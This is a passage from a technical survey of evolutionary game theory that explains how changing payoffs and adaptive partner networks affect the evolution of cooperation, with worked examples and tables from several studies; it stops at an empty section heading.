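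A game that changes by a fixed, known rule can be treated as one larger game whose rules don't change. Suppose two herders share a private field that is rich after a year in which both hold back and poor after any other year, and both know this. The whole sequence of years is then a single game, and a strategy is a plan for what to do when the field is rich and when it is poor.

Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953 under the name stochastic games. A stochastic game has a set of states, each with its own payoff matrix, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the present state and the players' actions. The name also covers transition rules that involve no chance. A player's payoff for the whole game is

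π = (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀, u₁ and so on are the payoffs in successive rounds and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with one state. Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018), add that any stochastic game with n players can be treated as a repeated game with n + 1 players, in which the extra player does nothing but choose the next state by the transition rule.

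The enlargement preserves the usual analysis for players who look ahead. They can compare whole plans, and with discounted payoffs there is always an equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody gains by deviating alone. But some results about repeated games may fail. Patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because they can punish a defector later. Hilbe and colleagues describe a stochastic game in which the first player to defect alone collects b in every later round while the partner loses c, whatever either player does. The partner then can't punish the defector, and the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection. Cooperation becomes sustainable again if the players can always move from any state to any other.

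The enlarged game does not describe players who copy whatever is earning more at the moment, as in the models of population-wide environments, because such players ignore how their choices affect later payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues prove that if defectors earn more than cooperators in every state of a shared environment, cooperators die out however the environment responds. The payoff difference f_C − f_D is then negative at every level of cooperation and in every environment, so the share of cooperators, x, can only fall. If the environment switches between two donation games with the same cost c, the replicator equation is dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), the same as in a fixed environment.

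Players who copy one another can escape this result without foresight, as long as they compare payoffs over a whole relationship rather than a single round.

### How two losing games can support cooperation

Hilbe and colleagues modelled this with two donation games. Cooperating costs 1 in both, and it gives the partner b₁ = 2 in game 1 and b₂ = 1.2 in game 2. The pair plays game 1 after a round in which both cooperated and game 2 after any other round.

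A player's strategy determines its move from the state and both players' previous moves. Here the previous moves reveal the state, so there are only 16 strategies without deliberate randomness. These include always defecting, tit-for-tat (repeat the partner's last move), grim (cooperate only after mutual cooperation) and win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate only if both players made the same move last time). Players make the wrong move once in a thousand rounds. A population of 100 evolves by Szabó and Tőke's copying formula, applied to average payoffs over a very long relationship.

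Players mostly defected when they stayed in game 1 or in game 2 throughout. When the game changed with their behaviour, the population soon cooperated almost fully, mainly through win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy sustains cooperation because two players using it soon return to cooperating after one of them defects once. Both defect in the next round, because their last moves differed, and both cooperate in the round after that, because their last moves were the same.

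| Game | Defector's payoffs over three rounds | Total | Total without defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 only | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Game 2 only | 1.2, 0, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Changing game | 2, 0, 0.2 | 2.2 | 3 |

In game 2 alone, defecting pays. In game 1 alone, it costs nothing, which leaves win-stay, lose-shift open to replacement. In the changing game, the defector loses 0.8, because the players resume cooperation in the poorer game. In general, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of the changing game if

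2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c,

while a fixed game requires b ≥ 2c. Since b₁ is larger than b₂, the first condition is easier to meet than the corresponding condition for either game alone.

Cooperation depends more on which outcomes lead to the better game than on how much time players spend in it. With two games, there are eight ways to assign a next game to the three possible outcomes (both cooperate, one does, neither does). Players spent most of their time in game 1, the better game, under six of them, but cooperated under only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to game 1 and mutual defection to game 2. The game that follows a lone defection made no difference, because players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round, and mutual defection gives a payoff of 0 in either game.

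A changing game helps most when game 1 is moderately valuable, with b₁ between about 1.5 and 2.5. Below that range cooperation fails even with a changing game, and above it game 1 alone is enough to support cooperation. When pairs played for 10 to 100 rounds on average, cooperation was substantial in all three games, because the grim strategy could sustain it until somebody made a mistake. In longer relationships a mistake was almost certain, and with these payoffs only the changing game supported cooperation.

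Hilbe and colleagues also varied how sharply payoffs fall after a defection in a four-player public goods game. Contributions grew by a factor of 1.6 if everyone had cooperated in the previous round. In three versions, the factor fell to 1, which means no gain, if nobody had cooperated. These versions differed in the factor that applied when only some players had cooperated. In a fourth version, the factor never changed.

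| Fall in the factor | Factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cooperators | Cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6 throughout | 15% | 0.09 |

Groups whose resource collapsed at the first defection earned about six times as much as groups whose resource never deteriorated, even though no other version of the game offered lower returns.

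In another version, a defection may end the relationship. Suppose b₁ = 2, c = 1 and a pair would otherwise play for 1,000 rounds on average. A player who always defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 2 per round, compared with 1 for cooperating. If each defection has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the relationship, the expected number of rounds halves, so defecting earns no more in total than cooperating. Any higher chance protects even unconditional cooperators from unconditional defectors. But accidental defections can also end relationships, so average payoffs were highest when the chance was small but not zero.

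### When it helps to know the state

Herders cannot always tell how good a field is. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compares populations whose players know the current state with populations whose players know only the last moves. It uses two donation games with b₁ = 1.8, b₂ = 1.3 and c = 1.

In one example, any defection on a rich field makes it poor for one round, after which it recovers whatever the players do. Informed players learned to cooperate, while uninformed players mostly defected. Uninformed players can support cooperation only with win-stay, lose-shift. Against that strategy, a single defection brings payoffs of 1.8, 0 and 0.8 over three rounds, a total of 2.6, compared with 2.4 for cooperating throughout. The field is rich again when cooperation resumes, so the defector avoids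 the lower payoff from cooperating on a poor field. Informed players' most successful strategy keeps defecting when the field recovers and resumes cooperation only when it is poor. A defector then gets 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3 over four rounds, a total of 2.1, compared with 3.2 for cooperating.

A small change to the transition rule reverses the effect of information. Under the new rule, the poor field recovers only if at least one player cooperates on it. After a defection, win-stay, lose-shift leads the pair to resume cooperation on the poor field without knowing that it is poor. The defector gets 1.8, 0 and 0.3 over three rounds, a total of 2.1, which is less than the 2.4 from continued cooperation, so uninformed players cooperate. Informed players also cooperate, but less reliably. They have 256 strategies instead of 16, and some of these do almost exactly as well as win-stay, lose-shift while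 it is common. These strategies spread by chance, and defectors can exploit some of them.

Losses of this kind are rare. Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 deterministic transition rules for two players and two states. Information made no difference under 21 of them and raised cooperation under most of the others. Only two rules produced a sizeable loss at any of the payoffs tried. But when the influence of payoffs on copying is vanishingly weak, information helps under 16 rules and hurts under another 16. When that influence is stronger, they found no simple way to predict the effect from the transition rule.

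### A separate game on every link

All these strategies depend on memory. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) shows that a changing game can help cooperation even when players have no memory. Each player always cooperates or always defects, and each link of a network carries its own game. The network is fixed, as in the other network models of this section, so players' behaviour can change the payoffs on a link but cannot remove or create links.

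In the main example, everyone has k neighbours and each link carries one of two donation games, with the same cost c and with benefits b₁ and b₂, where b₁ is larger. In each step every player plays with all its neighbours, and death–birth updating then fills one dead player's place from among its neighbours. After that, every link updates: it carries game 1 if both players cooperated and game 2 otherwise. Selection is weak and the population is much larger than k. Su and colleagues find that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators if

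b₁/c > k − ξ(b₁ − b₂)/c, where ξ = (k − 1)/2.

If the two games are the same, this is the familiar rule b/c > k.

The extra term follows from the game each kind of pair usually plays. All links update in every step, but only one player is replaced, so games change much faster than strategies. Two cooperators are almost always in game 1, and a cooperator and a defector are almost always in game 2. The changing game therefore acts like a fixed game with R = b₁ − c, S = −c, T = b₂ and P = 0. For a fixed game on such a network, cooperators have the advantage if

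σR + S > T + σP, where σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

The factor σ gives extra weight to meetings between players with the same strategy, which clustering makes more common. Substituting the four payoffs gives σ(b₁ − c) − c > b₂. Multiplying by (k − 1)/2 and rearranging gives the rule of Su and colleagues.

For example, let k = 100, c = 1 and b₁ − b₂ = 1. Then ξ is 49.5, and the threshold for b₁ falls from 100 to 50.5. At that threshold, the benefit in game 2 is only 2 per cent lower than in game 1 (49.5 against 50.5), but this difference roughly halves the threshold because it equals the cost of cooperating. In a fixed donation game, a player gains c by defecting against a cooperator. Here, defecting also lowers the benefit the player receives by 1, so the gain is zero. Cooperators still lose 1 on every link to a defector, so they need a substantial benefit from one another.

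The threshold rises if the transitions run the other way. With the same numbers, the four possible combinations are as follows.

| Game after both cooperate | Game after one defects | Threshold for b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 101 |
| 2 | 1 | 150.5 |

In the last row, a defector plays the better game with a cooperating partner, while two cooperators play the worse one. The game that follows mutual defection has no effect, because two unconditional defectors earn 0 in either game. Hilbe and colleagues found the opposite, that the game after mutual defection mattered and the game after a lone defection did not. Memory explains the difference, because players using win-stay, lose-shift cooperate after mutual defection and so receive the payoffs of whichever game it led to.

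Changes that do not depend on behaviour have no comparable effect. If a coin toss decided whether each link switched to game 1 or game 2, the general formula of Su and colleagues would put the threshold for b₁ at 100.5, which means that the average benefit must exceed 100. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for games that change with outside conditions such as the seasons. Under weak selection, only the average over the games matters, so the model reduces to a fixed game. Feedback lowers the threshold because cooperators and defectors end up in different games, which cannot happen when the whole population shares one environment.

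Su and colleagues obtained a different condition for two update rules under which cooperation never has the advantage in a fixed donation game. With the copying formula of Szabó and Tőke, or with reproduction followed by random replacement, cooperators have the advantage if b₁ − b₂ > 2c. This condition does not depend on the number of neighbours, and the benefits matter only through their difference. It is much stricter than in the example above, because the benefit lost by moving to the worse game must be more than twice what a defector saves by not cooperating.

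They checked the results by simulation in populations of 500 with four neighbours each, averaging a million runs per setting, and the thresholds agreed well. The links don't all have to update at once. If only the links of the players competing for an empty place update, the threshold in the example with 100 neighbours is about 50.8 instead of 50.5. The exact formulas assume weak selection and equal numbers of neighbours, but simulations on networks with unequal numbers also showed that game transitions helped cooperators.

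### When cooperation makes defection more rewarding

In the favourable cases above, cooperation moved a pair to a better game. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* reverses the feedback. Each link is either poor or rich. Cooperation tends to make a link rich, but defection is the better choice on a rich link whatever the partner does.

| Link | R | S | T | P | Better choice |
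|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Rich | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Defect |

Two cooperators earn less on a "rich" link than on a "poor" one, despite the names. Links switch at random, with probabilities that depend on the pair.

| Pair | Chance that a poor link turns rich | Chance that a rich link turns poor | Share of time rich if the pair never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
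| One of each | 0.4 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Two defectors | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |

In each step of the model, either a player may copy a neighbour or all of one player's links may switch. The proportion of steps spent on links sets how fast links change relative to players' behaviour. Selection is strong, unlike in the model of Su and colleagues.

With 1,000 players who are all linked to one another, and with 70 per cent of steps spent on links, the population was bistable. It ended with all defectors if at most 20 per cent cooperated at the start, and with all cooperators if at least 40 per cent did. From 30 per cent, runs went either way. A calculation that is not in the study suggests why the population can be bistable even though the feedback rewards defection after cooperation. If links change so fast that each pair experiences the long-run mix in the table, the model again reduces to a fixed game,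 with average payoffs R = 3.55, S = 0.56, T = 3.44 and P = 0.60. This game is a stag hunt with a threshold at about 31 per cent. A defector gains on a rich link, but its defection keeps its links to cooperators poor more than half the time.

The reduction fails when links change slowly. Cooperators spread while links are poor, the links gradually turn rich, and defectors then spread until the links turn poor again. When 5 per cent of steps update links, the equations for a fully connected population predict a limit cycle that stays near full cooperation for a long time and then near full defection. In the simulations, one strategy died out by chance within one cycle. When 15 per cent of steps updated links and selection was somewhat weaker, the oscillations stayed further from the extremes and continued for as long as the simulations ran.

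Sparse networks removed both bistability and oscillations in simulations with 10,000 players. In the setting that is bistable when everyone is connected, cooperation rose from every starting level, even 1 per cent, when players had 10 neighbours each. With four neighbours, it moved to an intermediate level, again from every starting level. In the setting with the largest swings, oscillations died out on both networks, and cooperation settled at about 57 per cent with four neighbours. A sparse network does not always raise cooperation, because a fully connected population that starts above the bistable threshold ends with only cooperators.

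The swings can disappear on a sparse network because neighbours tend to resemble one another, even without distant parts of the network falling out of step. The study shows this with a pair approximation, a set of equations that tracks how often each kind of pair occurs on poor and rich links but contains no distances beyond immediate neighbours. Like the simulations, it predicts the loss of bistability and, with four neighbours, the end of the oscillations. With 10 neighbours and the slowest links, however, it predicts lasting swings where the simulated ones died out. All the simulations use the same two matrices and switching probabilities, so how far the effect of sparse networks extends to other games is uncertain.

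### Payoffs set by a neighbourhood

Some resources belong to a neighbourhood and not to a single link. In the model of Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas*, the payoffs from playing with a cooperator depend on how many cooperators there are in a player's group, which consists of the player and its neighbours:

R = 1 + αn_C/G and T = T₀(1 + αn_C/G).

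Here G is the size of the group, n_C is the number of cooperators in it, and α is the strength of the feedback. When α = 0, the game is fixed. More cooperation raises the reward and the temptation in the same proportion, which widens the gap between them if T₀ is above 1.

In a well-mixed population, this feedback does not change the outcome. Everyone faces the same level of cooperation and defectors always earn more, so they take over. On fixed networks, the feedback increased cooperation. With strong feedback (α = 10), cooperators survived at levels of temptation that eliminate them when payoffs are fixed. This held on square grids, random networks where everyone has four neighbours, and networks with hubs.

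An example on a grid shows how the feedback protects cooperators. Let T₀ = 1.1, α = 10 and P = S = 0, and consider a lone defector surrounded by cooperators. Four of the five players in its group cooperate, so it earns 9.9 from each neighbour, or 39.6 in total. Each neighbour earns 9 from each of three cooperators, or 27, so it is likely to copy the defector. Once one does, each of the two defectors has only three cooperators in its group and earns 7.7 from each, or 23.1. The cooperators beside them still earn 27, and one of the two defectors soon switches back. With fixed payoffs and the same T₀, each of the two defectors would earn 3.3 and the cooperators beside them 3, so defection could go on spreading.

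The same mechanism makes the last defectors very hard to remove. A lone defector earns far more than its neighbours, so it almost never copies them. Each time a neighbour copies it and one of the two then switches to cooperation, the defector either stays in place or moves by one place. It wanders across the grid this way until it meets another defector. Both then become weak, and one of them disappears. These meetings become less frequent as the number of defectors falls. On a grid of a million players, Szolnoki and Chen found that the share of defectors fell only logarithmically, whereas it fell exponentially in a fixed game that also ended in full cooperation. Stopping the simulation early would leave a small minority of defectors that appeared permanent.

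## Models in which players change partners and payoffs stay fixed

In this section's models, players can change their partners but not their payoffs. A herder whose neighbour never returns help, for example, can replace that neighbour but cannot change the effort of helping or the benefit of being helped. In most of the models, changing partners lets cooperators win where they would not on a fixed network. In one, however, cooperation spreads and then destroys the network that supported it.

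### When links change much faster than strategies

In 2006 Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, introduced a model of "active linking" that has an exact solution when links change fast. An unlinked pair of players forms a link at rate α_iα_j, the product of the two players' eagerness to make links. A linked pair breaks its link at rate γ_ij, which depends on their strategies, i and j. If N_ij is the number of possible pairs with these strategies and X_ij is the number that are linked, then

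dX_ij/dt = α_iα_j(N_ij − X_ij) − γ_ij X_ij.

Forming and breaking balance when the linked share of pairs is

φ_ij = α_iα_j/(α_iα_j + γ_ij).

If links change much faster than strategies, they reach this balance before anyone adopts a new strategy. Each pair is then linked for a fraction φ_ij of the time and earns that fraction of its usual payoffs. The population behaves like a well-mixed one playing a fixed game with each payoff multiplied by φ_ij.

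The numbers in this illustration are not from Pacheco and colleagues. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators are linked 90 per cent of the time and any other pair 30 per cent. This happens, for example, if every unlinked pair forms a link at rate 0.9, links between cooperators break at rate 0.1, and all other links break at rate 2.1.

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoff | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
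| Share of time linked | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effective payoff | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The changing links turn the original prisoner's dilemma into an effective stag hunt. When a share x of the players cooperate, cooperators earn 2.1x − 0.3 and defectors earn 0.9x, so cooperators earn more when x is above 1/4. If the links were fixed, defectors would take over from any starting mix.

For any donation game, Pacheco and colleagues find that full cooperation becomes stable if

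r > c/b, where r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC.

The quantity r measures how much less time a cooperator spends linked to a defector than to another cooperator. In the example, r is 2/3 and c/b is 1/3. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping a relative if relatedness exceeds c/b.

A lone cooperator among defectors loses in this game, however selective the links are. Multiplying a payoff by a positive fraction does not change its sign, so S stays negative while P stays zero. In a snowdrift game S is positive, so a lone cooperator gains even without link feedback. Fast links can turn the snowdrift game into a harmony game. If two cooperators split the cost c and either one's effort gives both players b, this happens when r exceeds c/(2b).

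Players in this model can gain or lose links overall, so cooperators might win only because they end up with more partners. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, kept the total number of links constant. When a link breaks, one of its two players, picked at random, forms a new link with a random stranger. Only the chance of breaking depends on the two players' strategies, but this is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as before. In effect, the model divides each payoff by the chance that the link producing it breaks. Full cooperation is therefore stable if links between a cooperator and a defector are more than T/R times as likely to break as links between cooperators (1.5 times with the payoffs above).

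Wu and colleagues also found that cooperators need a smaller initial share if links between defectors break easily. In their game two defectors earn something from each other, and they earn less when their links are short-lived. The result is surprising because these breaks also free defectors to find new cooperators to exploit.

The reduction to a fixed game fails when links don't change fast enough. Pacheco and colleagues simulated 100 players who all began linked to one another, half of them cooperators, in a game whose effective threshold was about 35 per cent. When links changed quickly, nearly every run ended in full cooperation. When they changed slowly, almost none did, because defectors took over before the network could change. The outcome switched within a roughly tenfold range of relative speeds, and the formulas held outside that range. Wu and colleagues' simulations also departed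 from their formula when links changed more slowly or selection was weak. Under weak selection, cooperation was high in some settings where the formula predicted little of it.

### When links and strategies change at similar speeds

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, studied the intermediate case by simulation. Their players know only their own neighbours. A player is satisfied with a link if the partner cooperates and dissatisfied otherwise, whatever the player's own strategy. If both are satisfied, the link stays. If a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to keep the link. Szabó and Tőke's formula gives the probability that each gets its way, which is higher for the player with the higher payoff. If the cooperator gets its way, it moves its link to a random neighbour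 of the defector, which is a reasonable choice for a player with little information because the defector has also been looking for cooperators. If two defectors are linked, the link always moves, and the same formula gives the probability that each keeps it.

Defectors have the same right to change partners as cooperators, which answers Perc and Szolnoki's objection that some models let only cooperators choose. The outcome of a contest over a link is also nearly random. With β = 0.005, a cooperator whose total payoff is 30 below the defector's still manages to leave 46 per cent of the time.

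The simulations had 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, with an average of 30 links each. In the hardest game tested, the payoffs were R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, so the benefit of help was only twice its cost. On a fixed network of this degree, the rule b/c > k for death–birth updating would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost. Cooperators died out when W, the number of link updates per strategy update, was small, but eliminated the defectors when W was above a critical value of about 4.

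Four link updates per strategy update (W = 4) is a modest speed. Each link has two ends, so about eight of a player's 30 links come up for reconsideration between strategy updates. The critical value of W rises with the number of links, since a player with more links has more bad ones to replace. It also rises with β, because cooperators who earn less than defectors then survive for less time. The network is most unequal near the critical value, where the few surviving cooperators attract links from everyone and become hubs, which helps cooperation spread. At higher W, more cooperators survive and compete for the same links, so the inequality falls.

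Faster link changes always helped cooperators in this model, but they do not always help players who learn. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) simulates players who use Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each player learns separately about each neighbour, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another. It also learns whether to drop a neighbour who defected while it cooperated. Equations for players who adapt both their actions and their links to the results of repeated games go back at least to *Replicator Dynamics of Co-Evolving Networks* (2011).

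Weng and Lee varied how often players could change partners. The network had 50,000 players with an average of four links each, and some players were hubs. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, where D is the strength of the dilemma.

| Partner changes allowed | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Every round | Above 90% for most values of D up to about 0.18 |
| Every 100 rounds | Much lower, especially when D is above 0.15 |
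| Every 10,000 rounds | Partly recovers when D is low, stays low otherwise |

When players could change partners every round, hubs cooperated almost completely and stabilized the behaviour of their neighbours. When players could change partners only every 100 rounds, hubs lost this influence, and players with few links cooperated much less. At an interval of 10,000 rounds, hubs slowly regained some of their influence. These results show where in the network cooperation fails, but not why an interval of 100 rounds is worse for cooperation than one of 10,000.

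How players found new partners mattered as much as how they learned to drop old ones. With D = 0.18, learners who looked for a cooperator, or for someone who behaved like themselves, kept cooperation above 80 per cent at every interval. Learners who took a random new partner did well except at intervals of around 100 rounds. Players who did not learn about links, but cut them with a fixed probability of 10 per cent, came close to full cooperation if they could do so every round and then look for a cooperator. Learning about links is therefore unnecessary when changes are frequent and players can recognise cooperators. Only a player who has just cooperated with a defector may leave, unlike in the model of Santos and colleagues, so the rules themselves give cooperators part of their advantage.

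### Near-full cooperation with sudden collapses

Reducing a changing network to a single equation for x also hides any cycles. Links reflect past behaviour, as slowly regrowing grass does, so they can produce cycles too. *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross, 2009) reports such cycles in a snowdrift game with R = 0.6, S = 0.2, T = 1 and P = 0. With these payoffs, a third of the players in a well-mixed population would cooperate.

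In each step of the model, a randomly chosen link moves with probability p. Otherwise, one of its two players copies the other's strategy. When a link moves, one player keeps it and connects to a random member of the population. The player whose strategy is doing better on average across the whole population is more likely to keep the link. The rule favours whichever strategy is ahead, which may well be defection, and players neither punish defectors nor single them out for avoidance.

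When success had almost no influence on who kept a link, cooperators and defectors coexisted at steady levels, whatever the speed p at which links changed. When its influence was strong, they settled at steady levels only at low p. At higher p their levels oscillated, and the swings became larger and slower as p increased, until long periods of almost full cooperation alternated with short bursts of defection.

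A cycle begins when cooperators happen to earn slightly more than defectors. The cooperators then keep more of their links, so more links join two cooperators. This raises their payoffs further, and other players copy them. Eventually almost everyone cooperates and has many cooperating neighbours. A cooperator who switches to defection still has those neighbours and earns a great deal from them. Others copy the defector faster than players can move their links away, and cooperation collapses.

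Zschaler and colleagues reproduced this with three equations, one for the share of cooperators, one for the number of links between cooperators and one for the number between defectors. As p rises, the top of the cycle moves closer to full cooperation and finally reaches it. Full cooperation is a saddle point, a resting state that attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. The population changes more slowly as it approaches such a point, so an infinite population would spend almost all its time there. Cooperators and defectors earn the same on average over a complete cycle, but cooperators prevail because the population spends more time in states where they are common.

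Small populations can reach full cooperation, which is an absorbing state. In finite populations of more than about 100, chance events eventually set off a wave of defection, and cooperation collapses. These collapses come at irregular intervals, which are longer on average in larger populations.

When success very strongly influences who keeps a link, near-full cooperation appears above p ≈ 20/21, or 20 link moves for every change of strategy. Players in these simulations had 20 links on average, so one change of strategy alters the type of about 20 links, while one link move alters one. The two processes therefore change links at the same overall rate when p = 20/21.

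The long periods of near-full cooperation also required players to know each strategy's average payoff across the whole population. When they judged a strategy only by the payoffs of nearby players, the population still oscillated, but in smaller swings, which grew as players looked further across the network. Zschaler and colleagues suggest that the mass media might supply such knowledge, and that the mechanism might contribute to sudden failures of cooperation in society, but they offer no data on either point. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) describes the mechanism as surprisingly generic and notes that it appears in other games on adaptive networks.

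### How success can destroy the network that supports it

Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, reaches a much less hopeful result. In this model, players inherit their tendency to make links and do not choose partners by their behaviour.

The population has 100 players. In each step one dies at random, and another reproduces to fill the place, with a chance that rises by 10 per cent for each extra unit of payoff. The newborn always links to its parent. It also links to each of the parent's neighbours with probability p_n, which Akçay calls social inheritance, and to each other member of the population with probability p_r, which is random linking. A cooperator pays a fixed cost C and produces a total benefit B, which it divides equally among its neighbours. A player with d links therefore has the payoff

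u = (sum of B/d_j over its cooperating neighbours j) − C if it cooperates − d·C_link,

where d_j is the number of links that neighbour j has and C_link is the cost of keeping a link. At first, links are free and C is 0.5.

When the probabilities of social inheritance (p_n) and random linking (p_r) were fixed, cooperation lasted only if p_r was low. Newborns then connect mostly to their parent and its neighbours, and they usually share the parent's strategy, so cooperators mostly help other cooperators. Random links mix the population and remove this advantage. Social inheritance made little difference, except that very high values of p_n harmed cooperators by making the network dense. Individuals then have many neighbours in common, and each neighbour receives only a small share of the benefit B.

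Akçay then let offspring inherit both probabilities, with mutation. With B = 2, the runs started at p_n = 0.5 and p_r = 0.001, so fewer than one newborn in ten made any random link. Cooperation spread quickly. But in a population of cooperators almost any new link brings some benefit, so players who made more random links had more offspring. As the average p_r rose, defectors met cooperators more often, and cooperation collapsed. Random linking kept rising after the collapse, though under weaker selection, so the conditions that had first favoured cooperators did not return. Selection hardly acted on p_n, which drifted both up and down across 200 runs.

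Under the payoff formula, the extra links did not increase the population's total benefit. A cooperator gives away a total of B however many neighbours it has, so when a player forms a new link to it and gains a share, the shares of the cooperator's other neighbours shrink.

Making links costly can stop this process. If everyone cooperates and each player has d links, a new link is worth roughly B/d to the player who makes it, so it is worth making only if B/d exceeds C_link. With B = 2 and C_link = 0.4, players stop gaining from new links at about five. This rough calculation is not in Akçay's paper, but it agrees with the direction of the simulations, in which cooperation over 100,000 generations was more common when links were more costly. It also helps to explain what Akçay calls a paradox of enrichment, in which raising B first increased cooperation and then reduced it when links had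 a moderate or high cost. A larger benefit makes more links worth having (B = 4 would raise the limit from five to ten), and p_r evolves upwards again.

At B = 2, a population with C_link = 0.4 cooperated more than one with free links, but its average fitness was lower. The link costs may explain this. If everyone cooperates and has d links, the average payoff is B − C − d·C_link, or 1.5 − 0.4d, which is negative when players have four or more links each. Individual players can still gain from a fourth link, because they take their share of B from others. As C_link rose from zero, average fitness first fell and then rose.

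Link costs also preserve cooperation only if each extra link brings less benefit than the last. In a version where a cooperator gives each neighbour a full benefit and bears a separate cost for each, every extra link to a cooperator is worth as much as the one before. If cooperating is worthwhile at all, that value exceeds the cost of the link, so players keep adding links and cooperation collapses.

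Two additions gave better results. The first was to hold social inheritance high for an outside reason, such as young animals staying near their parents' companions. Offspring then inherit most of their parents' random links along with the cost of those links, which keeps p_r low even at a modest link cost. The second was an extra benefit that only two cooperators can produce together. With costly links, this kept cooperation stable and raised average fitness, but left a very sparse network.

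Akçay identifies an earlier model as the closest to this one. In the earlier model, newcomers copy a successful player's strategy and, with probability q, each of that player's links. They make no random links, and q does not evolve. With 100 players and b/c = 3, a cooperating population withstands a single new defector over a wide range of q, then becomes vulnerable quite abruptly as q increases. As q approaches this point, the population takes longer to get rid of the defector, the defector's strategy spreads further before it dies out, and the average number of links rises. The number of links is the most consistent of these signs across different strengths of selection, but under weak selection it is a reliable warning only shortly before the collapse. Early warning matters because a single cooperator who enters a population of defectors seldom restores cooperation. Outside a simulation,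 however, an observer would have to know who is defecting and with whom, which is difficult to find out.

### Why the models disagree

In the models of Pacheco, Wu and Santos and their colleagues, players leave defectors sooner than they leave cooperators, and in Weng and Lee's they may leave only defectors. Cooperators in these models therefore spend more of their time with each other than they would in a well-mixed population. In Akçay's model, newborns make random links to defectors as readily as to cooperators, so each random link brings the population closer to being well mixed. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a mathematical treatment of learning players, similarly describes the common finding of this research as being that rules for choosing partners support cooperation when they make cooperators meet each other more often or for longer.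 Zschaler and colleagues' model falls between the two groups because its links favour successful players, which helps cooperators when they are ahead and defectors when defectors are ahead. The result is near-full cooperation interrupted by collapses.

Changes in links can help cooperators even when they don't depend on the players' behaviour. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) studies populations that switch at random from one network to another. Switching between two random networks tends to hinder cooperation, perhaps because it breaks up clusters of cooperators. But in many networks made up of separate communities, switching strongly promotes cooperation, even when each network would hinder it if fixed.

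The models also differ in what they allow to evolve. In Akçay's model, cooperation survives random links as long as p_r stays at a low fixed value, and collapses only when p_r can rise. In the models of Pacheco, Santos and their colleagues, the players' eagerness to form links and readiness to break them are fixed. Akçay argues that cooperation would probably collapse in these models too if those traits could evolve. In a population where nearly everyone cooperates, a player gains little by being choosy, so choosiness would fade and leave the population open to defectors.

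The active-linking example, in which a pair forms a link at rate 0.9 and full cooperation is stable, supports part of this argument. If the rate rises while the breaking rates stay the same, a cooperator and a defector who part soon link up again, and the difference between good and bad partners shrinks. Above a rate of 3.9, T's effective value exceeds R's, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The rate is the product of two players' eagerness, so it passes 3.9 if everyone becomes slightly more than twice as eager. Selection would favour this change, because each additional link between cooperators is worth b − c and keeping it does not reduce their payoffs.

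Some evidence points the other way. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) starts from the observation that individuals respond differently to bad partners, and asks how evolution shapes those responses. Zschaler and colleagues cite this work as showing that players can enter an arms race to respond ever more swiftly, which promotes cooperation. This race requires defectors to escape from, but Akçay's argument concerns populations with hardly any left. Akçay notes that in earlier models of pairs, choosiness lasted only if mutation or immigration kept partners varied enough. Cooperators may therefore stay choosy if a few new defectors keep arriving, while a population that has been free of defectors for a long time may be less prepared for the next one.

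## A simulated society with both feedbacks

When links can move but payoffs stay fixed, the reward for defecting against a given cooperator stays the same throughout a run. Lee and colleagues let both links and payoffs change. In their multiadaptive game, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2011, players copy successful neighbours and take over their contacts, while the temptation to defect changes with the level of cooperation in the whole population. Depending mainly on the initial temptation, the population settles at half cooperators, all cooperators, or none. These results come from simulations, and a simplified pair of equations reproduces only some of them.

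### The model step by step

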